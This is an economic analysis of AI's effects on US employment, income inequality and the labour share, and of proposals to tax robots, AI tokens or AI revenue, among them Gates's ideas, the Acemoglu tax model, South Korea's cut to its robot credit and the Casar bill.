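CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The job losses also don't look much like the result of AI automation. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing lost 13,000, and government lost 12,000, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI.

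The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better guide than the unemployment rate, which can fall when people retire or stop looking for work. Berger puts that share at 80.7% in November, unchanged from October. But it leaves out most of the workers for whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap, since they are 22 to 25.

Heather Long, the chief economist of Navy Federal Credit Union, describes the job market as "low hire, low fire". Slow hiring makes it harder to find a first job, with or without AI, and would hurt occupations that people enter after university.

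### How much AI has added to the economy

Another reason not to rely on the unemployment rate is that building AI creates work. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would have looked like without the boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, it was above its earlier trend by an amount equal to 1.3% of American GDP. But about 1 percentage point of this was imported equipment, which doesn't add to GDP. The boom raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

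The rise in share prices matters more, because people spend more when their shares are worth more. Together, the construction and higher share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6% and reduced the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Without them, unemployment might now be around 4.3%. That difference is roughly half a million people, so AI could already have displaced a few hundred thousand workers without a visible rise in the unemployment rate, though this doesn't mean that it has.

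Furman's estimate leaves out productivity gains, which AI would have to deliver for Gates to be right about either jobs or growth. If software takes over half of an office's work, the office should produce as much as before with fewer hours of human labour. Furman sees small signs of such gains, but calls them "debatable and not large".

American output per hour grew quickly over the year to early 2026, by roughly 2.5%. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that technology is not the reason. Output per hour can also rise when firms use their existing staff and machines more intensively, or when workers have more equipment. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of productivity, which removes both effects, rose by only 0.07% over the same year. Carollo and colleagues also trace most of the recent improvement to causes that predate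 today's AI.

A single-year figure that close to zero is not very reliable, and it does not include much of 2026. Still, it would be strange for AI to have already replaced large numbers of people without making the remaining workers noticeably more productive. The figure is also a problem for Gates's reply to economists that AI will bring so much growth that a country can tolerate a little inefficiency, because that growth has not yet arrived.

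### AI fortunes and who owns shares

Stock market wealth, however, has grown unevenly. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about 40% of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

Most of that gain goes to people who were already rich, since the top 1% own more than half of the stock market, according to a Federal Reserve figure that Pringle cites. The figure is a poor measure of AI's effect, because the top 1% already owned about half of the market before ChatGPT. If every share doubles in price, everyone's holdings double in value and the top 1% still own half.

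When stock prices rise, the top 1%'s share of all wealth rises too, because ordinary families own relatively few stocks and have much of their money in houses. Suppose a country has $40 of stocks and $60 of other wealth, and the top 1% own 50% of the stocks and 20% of the rest. They have $32 out of $100. If stock prices rise by half, they have $42 out of $120, or 35%, although they still own half of the stocks.

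The largest gains go to founders and early investors. In October, Anthropic's seven founders held about $99 billion in its stock. The company first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion. The share price rose 17% that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic became about $2.5 billion richer between the offering and the close of trading. Within a week the price had fallen below what the first buyers paid, Fortune reported, but by 4 December it was about 45% above what they paid.

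Share prices of AI companies are this high because investors expect large profits. Gates expects the same when he says the gains will go to a small group. If competition keeps those profits low, share prices will fall and much of the new inequality will disappear. A government that wants to tax these fortunes therefore has to decide whether to do so before anyone knows if they will last.

### The labour share and the top 1%

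Share prices can rise without workers earning less, so Gates's argument about inequality depends more on income, particularly the labour share, which is the portion of output paid to workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share at about 54% of business output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. It was above 60% in 2000, and most of the fall happened before ChatGPT was released.

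Workers' share of income has probably kept falling. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November 2026. If workers also produce about 2.5% more per hour, as they did in the year to early 2026, wages per unit of output rise by only about 0.5%. A business that raises its prices by more than that pays out a smaller share of its revenue in wages, and consumer prices rose by 3.7%. These measures cover slightly different periods and leave out benefits such as health insurance, but workers' pay is falling behind both prices and output.

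AI is unlikely to be the main cause if it has added little to productivity so far. An example with illustrative figures helps show what it could do later. In a country that earns $100, $60 goes to workers and $40 to owners of capital. The top 1% receive 10% of the wages, because some of them are highly paid, and 40% of the income from capital, which gives them $6 plus $16, or 22% of the country's income.

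AI now raises the country's income to $120 while wages stay at $60, so the labour share drops from 60% to 50%. The top 1% still get $6 in wages but now get $24 from capital, for a total of $30, or 25% of national income. In general, if the top 1% receive a fraction *w* of wages and *k* of capital income, and the labour share is *L*, their share of all income is

*wL* + *k*(1 − *L*).

Each 10-point fall in the labour share therefore adds 10 × (*k* − *w*) points, or 3 points here. If capital income were spread as evenly as wages, *k* would equal *w* and the fall would add nothing.

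In this example the other 99% also gain, from $78 to $90. But all their gain comes from owning capital, so someone who lives entirely on wages gains nothing. That explains the appeal of a public stake in AI companies. If a public fund owned a quarter of all capital and paid its income equally to everyone, the top 1% would receive about 20% of national income after AI, less than before.

AI could also narrow pay gaps between workers. The jobs that language models do best are often well paid, and if AI lowers the earnings of lawyers and programmers but not of carers and builders, wages will become more equal even as the gap between owners and workers widens. This would reduce *w*. In the example, a fall in *w* from 10% to 4% would offset the whole increase in the top 1%'s share, but a fall that large is unlikely while so many of the highest earners own or run the companies that benefit.

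### What would show whether Gates is right

Gates predicts that AI will permanently reduce the number of jobs over about a decade, with the largest effect coming only once AI makes almost no mistakes. Today's figures can't confirm or refute this, because while most firms hardly use AI, the economy would look much the same whether Gates or Huang turned out to be right about the next ten years.

Gates's case would gain early support if firms began dismissing experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI. So far, they have mainly hired fewer beginners. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month, so an employment gap among older workers should appear there before it affects national unemployment. People who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out are now moving into the 26-to-30 age group, where workers in the most exposed jobs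 already show a gap of 5 to 7 percentage points, although only the larger estimate is statistically clear. A growing gap would mean that young people who missed out on a first job are not catching up, while a gap that closes as AI continues to improve and spread would mean that AI delayed their careers but did not end them.

Permanent job loss is the hardest part of the forecast to test, because employment also falls in ordinary recessions. Gates would be right about what makes AI different from the Great Depression if the share of 25-to-54-year-olds in work dropped by several percentage points and stayed down after output had recovered, while productivity grew quickly. If people instead moved into new kinds of work, as they did when farm jobs declined, he would be wrong.

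If AI shares crashed, the resulting unemployment could be mistaken for AI taking people's jobs. Furman estimates that if the data centre boom ended and the share price gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Unemployment would rise because investors had stopped funding AI, so productivity would not improve, and construction workers would be at least as likely to lose their jobs as paralegals.

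Politicians who want to wait for evidence have to choose what to measure. Anthropic's framework starts at about 5% unemployment, well above the current rate. Alex Bores and Greg Casar also want payments or taxes that grow with the number of jobs lost to AI. A plan that relied on the unemployment rate could do nothing for years while young people settled for worse jobs, then take effect in a recession that had nothing to do with AI. Employment by age and occupation, from payroll records, would be a better trigger, though the Stanford results show that the answer can depend heavily on which adjustments economists make.

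Gates's claim about who gains from AI needs different evidence. Rising profits at AI companies, a fall in labour's share of income and faster productivity growth would together support it. The claim would look much weaker if AI became cheap and competition forced companies to pass most of the savings on to customers, even if a great many people lost their jobs.

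## Whether the tax system favours machines over workers

Gates says the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." He is right about the United States, but the rule he complains about, expensing, is not the main reason. Expensing lets firms deduct the cost of a machine immediately, which Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens*, described as a loophole. But firms also deduct wages immediately. Buying a robot that lasts five years is like paying five years' wages in advance, and in both cases the firm gets its deduction when it spends the money.

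The bias comes mostly from taxes on wages, which don't apply to machines. On a $50,000 salary, the employer owes $3,825 in payroll tax. Because the worker owes the same amount plus income tax, the employer may also have to offer a higher wage to attract anyone.

Payroll tax is a smaller share of pay in the best-paid jobs. TechSpot breaks the 7.65% that employers and workers each pay into 6.2% for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare, and the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's pay in 2026. For a lawyer who earns $300,000, the employer's payroll tax is about 5% of pay. But the lawyer's income tax is much higher than an office assistant's, so the total tax on the lawyer's work is still larger.

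### What an immediate write-off is worth

If a firm buys a $250,000 robot, deducting the full price immediately saves it $52,500 in tax. Spreading the deduction over five years saves the same total in yearly instalments of $10,500. At a discount rate of 7%, with the first saving a year away, those instalments are worth only about $43,000 today.

Expensing is therefore worth about $9,500 to this firm, a little under 4% of the robot's price. Without expensing, the robot would have to earn about 5% more before tax to be worth buying, so ending expensing would work much like a 5% tax on robots. Both Rebelo and colleagues and Beraja and Zorzi calculated that the best robot tax for the next few years would be close to that rate. The employer's payroll tax adds 7.65% to the cost of a worker.

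The benefit of expensing depends heavily on interest rates. At a discount rate of 2%, it would be worth only about $3,000 on the same robot. Expensing is worth more for machines that firms would otherwise write off slowly. If they otherwise had to spread the deduction over ten years, it would be worth about $15,600 at a 7% rate.

Equal tax treatment can become a subsidy when a firm borrows to buy a machine. Suppose a $100 machine brings in $106 a year later and then wears out, and the firm can borrow at 7%. Without taxes, the firm would lose $1. With a 21% tax and an immediate deduction for the machine's full cost, it gets $21 back right away and borrows only $79. A year later it pays $22.26 in tax on the machine's earnings and $84.53 to the lender, but deducting the interest saves it $1.16, so it ends up 37 cents ahead.

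A firm can also deduct interest on money it borrows to pay wages, but the deduction is worth much more for machines because they tie up money for years. If the lender pays tax on the interest, that offsets some of the subsidy, but many lenders, such as pension funds, do not pay it.

Comparing a robot with a worker also leaves out the payroll tax on the people who built the robot. A manufacturer that pays $100,000 in American wages to make a robot owes $7,650 in payroll tax, which it has to recover through the robot's price. This makes the robot's tax advantage smaller than it looks, though an imported robot adds nothing to American payroll tax. An AI developer needs hardly any extra staff to serve one more customer, so the price of an additional token includes little payroll tax.

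Gates's complaint about write-offs doesn't really apply to tokens. A law firm that replaces a paralegal with an AI service deducts the cost of the service as an ordinary expense, just as it deducted the paralegal's wages. It could do so even if Congress abolished expensing, because it hasn't bought a machine. Abolishing expensing would affect the firm only indirectly, by making AI companies pay more tax when they bought servers. If servers made up half the cost of a token, its price might rise by 2% or 3%, and the firm would still save the payroll tax on the paralegal's wages.

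### How heavily the United States taxes labour and capital

The best-known estimate of the overall bias comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). They calculated *effective tax rates*, which measure how much tax people and firms pay after deductions and credits.

The estimate for labour is based on the gap between what an employer spends on a worker and what the worker receives. It includes the employer's and worker's shares of payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10%. It also assumes that workers value a dollar of benefits, such as health insurance, at only 65 cents, and counts the other 35 cents as a tax. The resulting rate is 25.5%, or 33.5% if the loss of some government support when people find work is also counted as a tax.

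To measure the tax on capital, the researchers calculated how much an investment must earn before tax to give investors the return they require. They did this separately for corporations and other businesses, and for investments funded by borrowing or by issuing shares, then averaged the results. They used the taxes that corporations actually paid, which averaged 17.5% of profits in 2018, when the official rate was 21%. They also allowed for the large share of stock held in retirement accounts and funds that owe no further tax. American households directly owned only 37% of corporate shares in 2018, down from 58% in 1981.

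Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective tax on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after Congress introduced full expensing in 2017. Faster write-offs account for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

The gap between the 25.5% tax rate on labour and the 5% rate on machines overstates the bias, because the two rates apply to different amounts. Labour taxes apply to the whole wage, while the tax on a machine applies only to what it earns beyond its depreciation, which for equipment is about 14% of its value each year. If investors want a 4% return after tax, a $100,000 machine has to earn about $18,100 a year at an effective rate of 5%, and about $19,300 at 25.5%. Taxing machines at the same rate as labour would therefore make them only about 6% more expensive to use.

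### How the bias could cost jobs

A small bias can still matter when a firm is almost indifferent between a person and a machine. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and costs the employer $53,825 with payroll tax, while a machine that does the same job costs $53,000 a year. The employer saves $825 a year by choosing the machine. If the worker pays 10% in income tax and finds no other job, the government loses $12,650 a year in income and payroll taxes. The worker gains only free time and loses about $41,000 a year in take-home pay.

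Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation" because it displaces a worker without making the economy much more productive. A machine that cost $20,000 a year would displace the same worker but save the employer almost $34,000. That saving is about 63% of the combined loss to the worker and the government, and it would cover the whole loss if the worker found another job that paid $20,000.

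Acemoglu and colleagues model an economy in which firms divide work into tasks and automate those that machines can do more cheaply. The higher the tax on labour compared with capital, the more tasks firms automate. They looked for the tax rates that would make people best off while raising the same revenue as the American system of the 2010s. Those rates were about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, almost the reverse of the actual ones.

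With those rates, employment would be 4.02% higher, counting extra hours as well as extra jobs, and the labour share would rise by 0.78 percentage points. The gain in wellbeing would be much smaller, equivalent to raising consumption by 0.38%, or about $190 a year for someone who spends $50,000. This is partly because people who work more give up free time they value.

Acemoglu and colleagues see no need for a separate tax on automation once the government has set these rates, a conclusion consistent with Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem. They would add one only if the government could not correct the other taxes.

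### What the estimate depends on

The result depends most on how much less people save when the government taxes capital. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 10% fall in the after-tax return eventually reduces the amount of capital by about 6.5%, a figure they took from studies of wealth taxes in countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands. In a comment published with their paper, the economist Eric Zwick pointed to an American estimate at least nine times as large. Another economist, Robert Hall, suggested that if saving responded without limit, the best tax on capital would be about 10%, roughly what the United States charged in the 2010s.

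The American estimate probably overstates the response to a permanent tax because it comes from a temporary tax break, which encourages firms to bring forward purchases they would have made anyway. The European studies followed people for only four to eight years, so they may understate it. Acemoglu accepted that the evidence is noisy. The bias remains in the model if the response is about 50% larger than he and his co-authors assumed, but the estimate Zwick cited is far larger than that.

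The model also assumes that employment would be too low even without taxes, because people who lose a job often earn less for many years afterwards. It makes no similar allowance for firms that struggle to raise money for good investments. When Acemoglu and colleagues added an equally large financing problem for firms, the gains from changing the tax rates fell by about half.

Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, raised the problem of foreign competition. A machine that saves a factory only a little money may keep it open when rivals abroad are automating too. Katz cited research which found that automation in France increased employment in industries that faced international competition, but not in others. A tax that discouraged so-so automation could then reduce employment in the factories it was supposed to protect.

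In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson rejects the proposal to tax capital more heavily. His employer, the Tax Foundation, sees expensing as removing an obstacle to investment, not as favouring machines. The two sides partly disagree about what equal treatment means. Expensing stops a profit tax from penalising a firm that invests its money instead of paying it out. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether taxes give the firm a reason to invest in a machine instead of hiring someone. A tax system can treat investing and spending equally and still favour machines over workers.

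### The 2025 tax law

Congress had scheduled full expensing to shrink from 2023 and disappear by 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, made it permanent. Greenberg Traurig's *2025 Tax Act Key Changes for Businesses and Individuals* explains that it applies to qualifying property that firms put into use after 19 January 2025. Qualifying property includes most equipment with a tax life of 20 years or less and some software.

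Permanent expensing probably brings the tax on equipment back to around the 5% that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for 2018, since the official corporate tax rate is still 21%. This is consistent with estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), in which effective rates under the new law are lowest on intangible assets, higher on equipment and highest on land. The report also estimates a negative rate on research and development, which means that the tax system subsidises it.

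According to RSM's *How 3 key OBBBA tax provisions affect business strategy*, the law also lets firms deduct the full cost of research done in the United States, including software development, immediately instead of over five years. Much of that cost is the pay of programmers and researchers, so from 2022 to 2024 their pay was an important exception to the rule that firms deduct wages straight away. The 2025 law removed that exception. This helps AI companies build products that replace workers, but it also makes the people who build those products cheaper to employ.

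Finally, Congress loosened the limit on interest deductions. Firms can generally deduct interest of up to 30% of a measure of their earnings, and that measure no longer subtracts write-offs on machines. A firm that earns $10 million before $4 million of write-offs can now deduct up to $3 million of interest instead of $1.8 million. Companies buying many machines benefit most because they have the largest write-offs. GBQ's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act* advises companies to recalculate how much they can afford to borrow.

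### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea has come closest to testing a robot tax. In August 2017, *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reported that President Moon Jae-in's government planned to reduce a tax credit for firms that invest in automation. The measure became known as a robot tax, although it reduced a subsidy for robots rather than taxing them.

According to The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), the credit fell from 3% to 1% of the purchase price for large companies and from 5% to 3% for medium-sized ones, while small firms kept a 7% credit. For a medium-sized firm, this raised the after-credit cost of a $100,000 robot from $95,000 to $97,000, or about 2%.

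*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It compares Korean industries with the same industries in Japan, and Korean industries that had many affected firms with those that had few. It then compares investment and employment at affected and unaffected Korean firms.

*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, a dissertation by Braun (2026), includes a later version of this joint work, which estimates that new robots fell by about 30% compared with Japan. Industries with more affected firms also cut back more. Investment at affected firms fell by almost 3% of their total assets, when the average firm invested only about 6% of its assets a year.

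That is a large response to a 2% price rise. Braun points out that American firms have also reacted strongly to modest changes in write-offs. But tax records show that only about a quarter of large Korean manufacturers claimed the credit, so such a large average effect is hard to explain. At about the same time, the government also cut research credits for large firms and a credit for safety equipment, which may explain some of the fall. The comparison with Japan would also pick up anything else that happened to Korean manufacturing after 2017.

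The effect on jobs is much less clear. The summary of Holtmann and colleagues' 2025 paper says that affected firms increased employment, but in the later version the average increase is 2% and not statistically significant. Only older and larger firms, which find it easier to raise money, clearly increased employment, by about 4%. Their total spending on staff hardly changed, so the new workers were probably low-paid.

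Those firms did not reduce their overall investment, but the younger and smaller firms cut theirs by more than 5% of their assets, and there is no clear evidence that they hired more people instead. Braun and her co-authors had no robot figures for individual firms, so they cannot show that the firms that hired more people were the ones that bought fewer robots. Kang and colleagues (2024), whom Braun cites, found a similar 3.8% rise in employment at a group of mid-sized firms, but lower pay per worker.

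Opponents of robot taxes take the Korean case as a warning. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, says taxing robots could stifle innovation, though it wrongly says the credit for large firms was cut from 7% to 3%. Despite having fewer robots, the older and larger firms increased their sales by about 6% compared with similar unaffected firms, and their operating profits rose by more. Braun and her co-authors conclude that the old credit had encouraged these firms to buy machines that were not worth their full price.

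They nevertheless see little need for a robot tax at present. Although ending a subsidy for robots may simply correct a mistake, taxing them could prevent useful investment. South Korea also has more robots per worker than any other country, so its firms were more likely to have bought too many.

### What faster write-offs did to American jobs

Most studies find that faster write-offs did not reduce employment in the United States, which they should have done if machines mainly replaced people. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020) compared counties whose industries benefited a lot from faster write-offs with counties whose industries benefited little. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the first group ended up with 3.3% more investment, 2% more employment and about the same wages.

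The tax break covers delivery vans and ovens as well as robots, and a firm that buys a van usually needs a driver. When equipment becomes cheaper, firms may also grow enough to hire people even if each task requires less labour. However, a comparison between counties does not account for jobs that moved from one to another. If a factory in Ohio expanded by taking customers from a factory in Indiana, employment would rise in Ohio but might not rise nationally.

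Total employment figures can also hide losses among some groups of workers. Tuzel and Zhang (2019) found that firms that bought more equipment because of the tax break hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Language models may not have the same effect, since they can do some of the work of skilled staff.

These studies count against a simple version of Gates's claim, but not against the argument of Acemoglu and colleagues, who also find that lower taxes on machines create jobs. They object that the government gives up far more revenue per job this way than it would by cutting taxes on labour.

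### Cutting payroll tax, slowing write-offs or taxing automation

Between 2000 and the mid-2010s, Congress roughly halved the effective tax on equipment and software. Acemoglu and colleagues used their model to compare this cut with three other changes that would have cost the government the same amount.

| Change from the tax rates of 2000 | Rise in employment | Revenue lost per extra job |
|---|---|---|
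| Cut the tax on machines from 20% to 10%, as Congress did | 1.01% | $162,851 |
| Cut the tax on labour from 25.5% to 21.1% | 3.56% | $45,954 |
| Cut the tax on machines to 8.6% and add an 11.4% automation tax | 2.43% | $67,316 |
| Cut the tax on labour to 18.2% and raise the tax on machines to 26.7% | 5.06% | $32,378 |

If these estimates are even roughly right, cutting payroll taxes is the most direct remedy. It would make workers cheaper relative to robots and AI services, without anyone having to define either. But it would also reduce revenue, and payroll taxes pay for state pensions, while Gates wants more money for retraining and the safety net. One answer, shown in the last row, is to recover some of the lost revenue from capital.

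Slower write-offs would be easy to introduce, because Congress would only have to change the number of years in an existing rule. But they would make both a nurse's ultrasound scanner and a robot that replaces warehouse staff more expensive, and would hardly affect a firm that buys tokens. They would also raise less than people might expect, because a firm that can't deduct a cost this year deducts it later. Zwick noted that, in official ten-year estimates for the 2017 tax law, faster write-offs cost less than a tenth as much as the cut in the profit tax rate, although the law allowed full expensing only temporarily.

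Acemoglu and colleagues favour taxing automation if Congress leaves other taxes unchanged. The best rate in their model is about 10%, so a firm would automate a task only if a machine reduced the task's cost by more than 10%. In the model, this tax would raise employment by 1.14% and government revenue by 1.41%, and lower output by 0.10%.

The model gives some support to a tax as large as the one Gates described to Ezra Klein. If a worker costs $21.53 an hour and the employer would owe $3.06 an hour in payroll tax on a robot, the employer will buy the robot only if it is more than 14% cheaper than the worker. That is not far from the model's 10%, even though $3.06 is a very large tax on a robot that costs $10 an hour.

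The two taxes would treat that $10 robot differently, however. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax machines only in tasks that people still do nearly as well, and might subsidise them in tasks they do much better than people. Gates would tax machines in both kinds of task. His tax would raise more money and would not require anyone to judge how good people are at each task, a job Katz thought would be daunting for a tax authority. But it would also make goods more expensive in industries where employers would choose the robot anyway.

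Etzioni, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, wants equal treatment of labour and capital. Governments could achieve much of this without a robot tax. A tax on billionaires would not be enough on its own, because it would not directly change what an employer pays for a machine or a worker. But it could help pay for a payroll tax cut. On a $50,000 salary, halving the employer's share would save the employer, and cost the government, about $1,900 a year.

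## Whether a tax on robots or AI tokens can be defined and collected

Congress would need to define a robot before taxing robots, though it could cut payroll tax without a definition. Gates has not offered one. TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* (2026) notes that his August essay proposes taxes without giving a detailed rate or mechanism.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes on things ranging from data centres' water use to layoffs. If the aim is to discourage employers from replacing people, the main options are to tax the machine, the displaced worker's old wage, the "unit of labour" Gates described to Ezra Klein, tokens, or revenue from selling AI.

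### The machine

The buyer of a robot would pay this tax, either as a fixed sum per robot or as a percentage of the price. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Four mechanical arms on one base could count as one robot or four. If the government charged a fixed sum per robot, manufacturers would sell the four arms as one.

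A tax charged as a percentage of a robot's price would not require counting robots, but it would still require distinguishing them from other machines. Engineers usually define an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that can do different jobs and moves along at least three axes. Under that definition, a machine that can only fill bottles would not be taxed, even if it replaced ten people. A definition broad enough to include it might also include tractors and dishwashers.

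Robots are hard to hide because they are large and a firm that wants to deduct their purchase price has to report it. Companies would therefore avoid the tax mainly by buying machines that fall just outside the definition or by moving production abroad.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed excise taxes (taxes on a particular product or activity) on automating technology, according to the Tax Foundation. His separate bill for public stakes in AI companies applies to companies rather than machines. It covers those with more than $200 million in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. Officials would still have to decide which robotics is "advanced", but only for a small number of large firms.

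The bigger problem with taxing machines is that it misses software, which does the office work Gates expects to disappear first.

### The displaced worker's wage

In 2017 Gates wanted a robot to be taxed roughly as much as the worker it replaced. The employer would owe the tax. The tax authority already knows the worker's last wage, but not whether a machine took the job.

Sometimes it is obvious that automation has displaced workers, as when a warehouse installs robots and dismisses hundreds of people. But Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, point out that a law firm might adopt AI and hire fewer paralegals. Firms also cut staff because of recessions, mergers, outsourcing and falling demand. The Stanford payroll study found that young workers have lost ground mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and a tax on displaced workers' wages would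 have missed almost all of that decline.

Wamhoff and his co-authors also consider new companies that use machines from the start. If an established firm automated 100 jobs that each paid $50,000, a tax equal to the lost payroll tax would cost it $765,000 a year. A start-up with the same machines and no former employees would owe nothing. It could then undercut the older firm, and the jobs would disappear anyway.

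Better records of AI-related layoffs would help a little. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, has co-introduced a bill that would make large employers report them. But if a tax depended on those reports, employers would have a good reason to attribute layoffs to other causes.

A tax on all layoffs, which is also on Ramzanali's list, avoids the need to determine whether automation caused a layoff. American states already do something similar by charging higher unemployment insurance taxes to employers that have laid off more people. However, such a tax makes firms more reluctant to hire anyone they might later have to dismiss.

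### Gates's "unit of labour"

According to TechSpot, Gates's newer idea is to charge the same payroll tax on a unit of work whether a person or a robot does it. The business using the machine would pay, and a start-up would owe as much as an older firm. The tax authority would have to measure how much human work the machine had done.

A tax on robots or AI can be defined and collected for some jobs. Suppose a call-centre worker on $25 an hour spends an average of 12 minutes on each call, including the wait between calls. Each call then costs $5 in wages, and the combined payroll tax of 15.3% on that is 76.5 cents. The government could charge that amount for every call a machine answered.

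Most work is harder to divide up. Computers also do a great deal that nobody would pay a person to do. A spreadsheet can do a calculation in a second that would take a clerk a week, but taxing it as a week's labour would be absurd. Lawmakers would therefore need a list of taxable tasks. Wamhoff and his co-authors consider a tax like this and expect Congress to struggle with the wording, partly because views on what machines should do keep changing. Companies could also avoid the tax by redesigning the task, as a bank would if it replaced customer service calls with an app that lets customers fix problems themselves.

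### Tokens

The AI company would pay a token tax and pass much of it on to customers. AI companies already count tokens to bill for them, which should make the tax easier to collect. But each company decides how its models divide text into tokens, and it can change the method. If the tax were a fixed sum per token, a company could halve its tax by making each token twice as long. The same sentence could also be taxed more in one language than in another, because the number of tokens varies between languages.

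Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Position* that a company could also cheat by reporting fewer tokens than it used, or by hiding the tokens a model generates while working towards its answer. They want the cloud companies that run AI models to check the counts against their own records. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generated its output.

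Irwin and his co-authors call the token tax enforceable, but they admit that researchers don't yet know how to do the first two checks. For now, auditors would have to rely on the last and most intrusive one. Cloud records are also a weaker check when the same company owns both the cloud and the model, as Google does.

Setting the tax as a percentage of the price avoids much of this trouble. Making tokens longer doesn't help a company if it has to charge more for each one. The tax authority can also compare the seller's accounts with its customers' invoices. Irwin and his co-authors propose a percentage, so their token tax is a tax on revenue from selling tokens.

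They would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, including a chatbot that replaces a call centre, as Korinek and Lockwood would in *The future of tax policy* (2026).

### AI revenue

Under a revenue tax, the seller pays a percentage of what customers spend on AI. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10% surcharge that AI companies would collect and the government would set aside for displaced workers. He says this would roughly match employers' payroll taxes, which he puts at 10%. The amounts match only if the AI costs as much as the worker. If $10,000 of AI replaces someone earning $50,000, the surcharge is $1,000, compared with $5,000 in payroll taxes.

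Companies can avoid a tax on AI revenue by selling AI as part of something else. Suppose office software costs $20 a month with AI features and $15 without. If the company stops selling the cheaper version, nobody can easily prove that $5 of the price is for AI, and the company might report only $1. It could also give the AI away and make money from advertising. A retailer that builds a model for its own warehouses has no AI revenue.

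### The Casar bill

Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) would measure both tokens and revenue to try to address several of these problems. He introduced it on 6 August 2026 with Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The bill covers certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.

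Under PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would pay the larger of two amounts each year. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models process. The second is 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus 3% of the value of certain deals with related companies.

Although people call this a token tax, most companies would probably pay it on revenue. A company that sold $10 billion of tokens at the market price would owe $200 million on the token measure and $300 million on the revenue measure. The token measure gives the higher figure only when a company receives less than two-thirds of its tokens' market value.

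This makes the token measure a useful defence against bundling. If the office software uses $4 of tokens a month and its maker reports $1 of AI revenue, the tax is 3 cents under the revenue measure and 8 cents under the token measure. The company would owe 15 cents if it reported the full $5, so it still gains by underreporting, but less than it would under the revenue measure alone. The token measure is harder to apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because the model has no market price.

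In his May op-ed *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) had wanted to measure tokens and computing power. Measuring tokens and revenue would be better. If engineers halve the computing needed to produce the same answer, a tax on computing falls by half even though the AI can replace just as many people.

The 2% and 3% rates would apply while the U-4 unemployment rate is at or below 5%, and both would rise by formula above that. U-4 counts the officially unemployed plus people who have given up looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. It is usually a few tenths of a point above the official rate, which was 4.0% in November, so the lowest rates would apply today. The tax on transactions would start a year after the bill became law. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

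Tying the rate to unemployment makes some sense when nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or help them. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) argues that this uncertainty makes any fixed policy too fragile. But U-4, like any unemployment measure, is a flawed trigger because it also rises in ordinary recessions and misses people who settle for worse jobs.

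In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, Brown University computer scientist Serena Booth says the tax "will raise little revenue" if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses. That is true only if AI also sells poorly. The 3% rate applies from the start, so a popular AI product that helped people do their jobs would still generate tax revenue.

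All the revenue would go to a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modelled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including childcare, housing and local news. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance comparable to federal employees', and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

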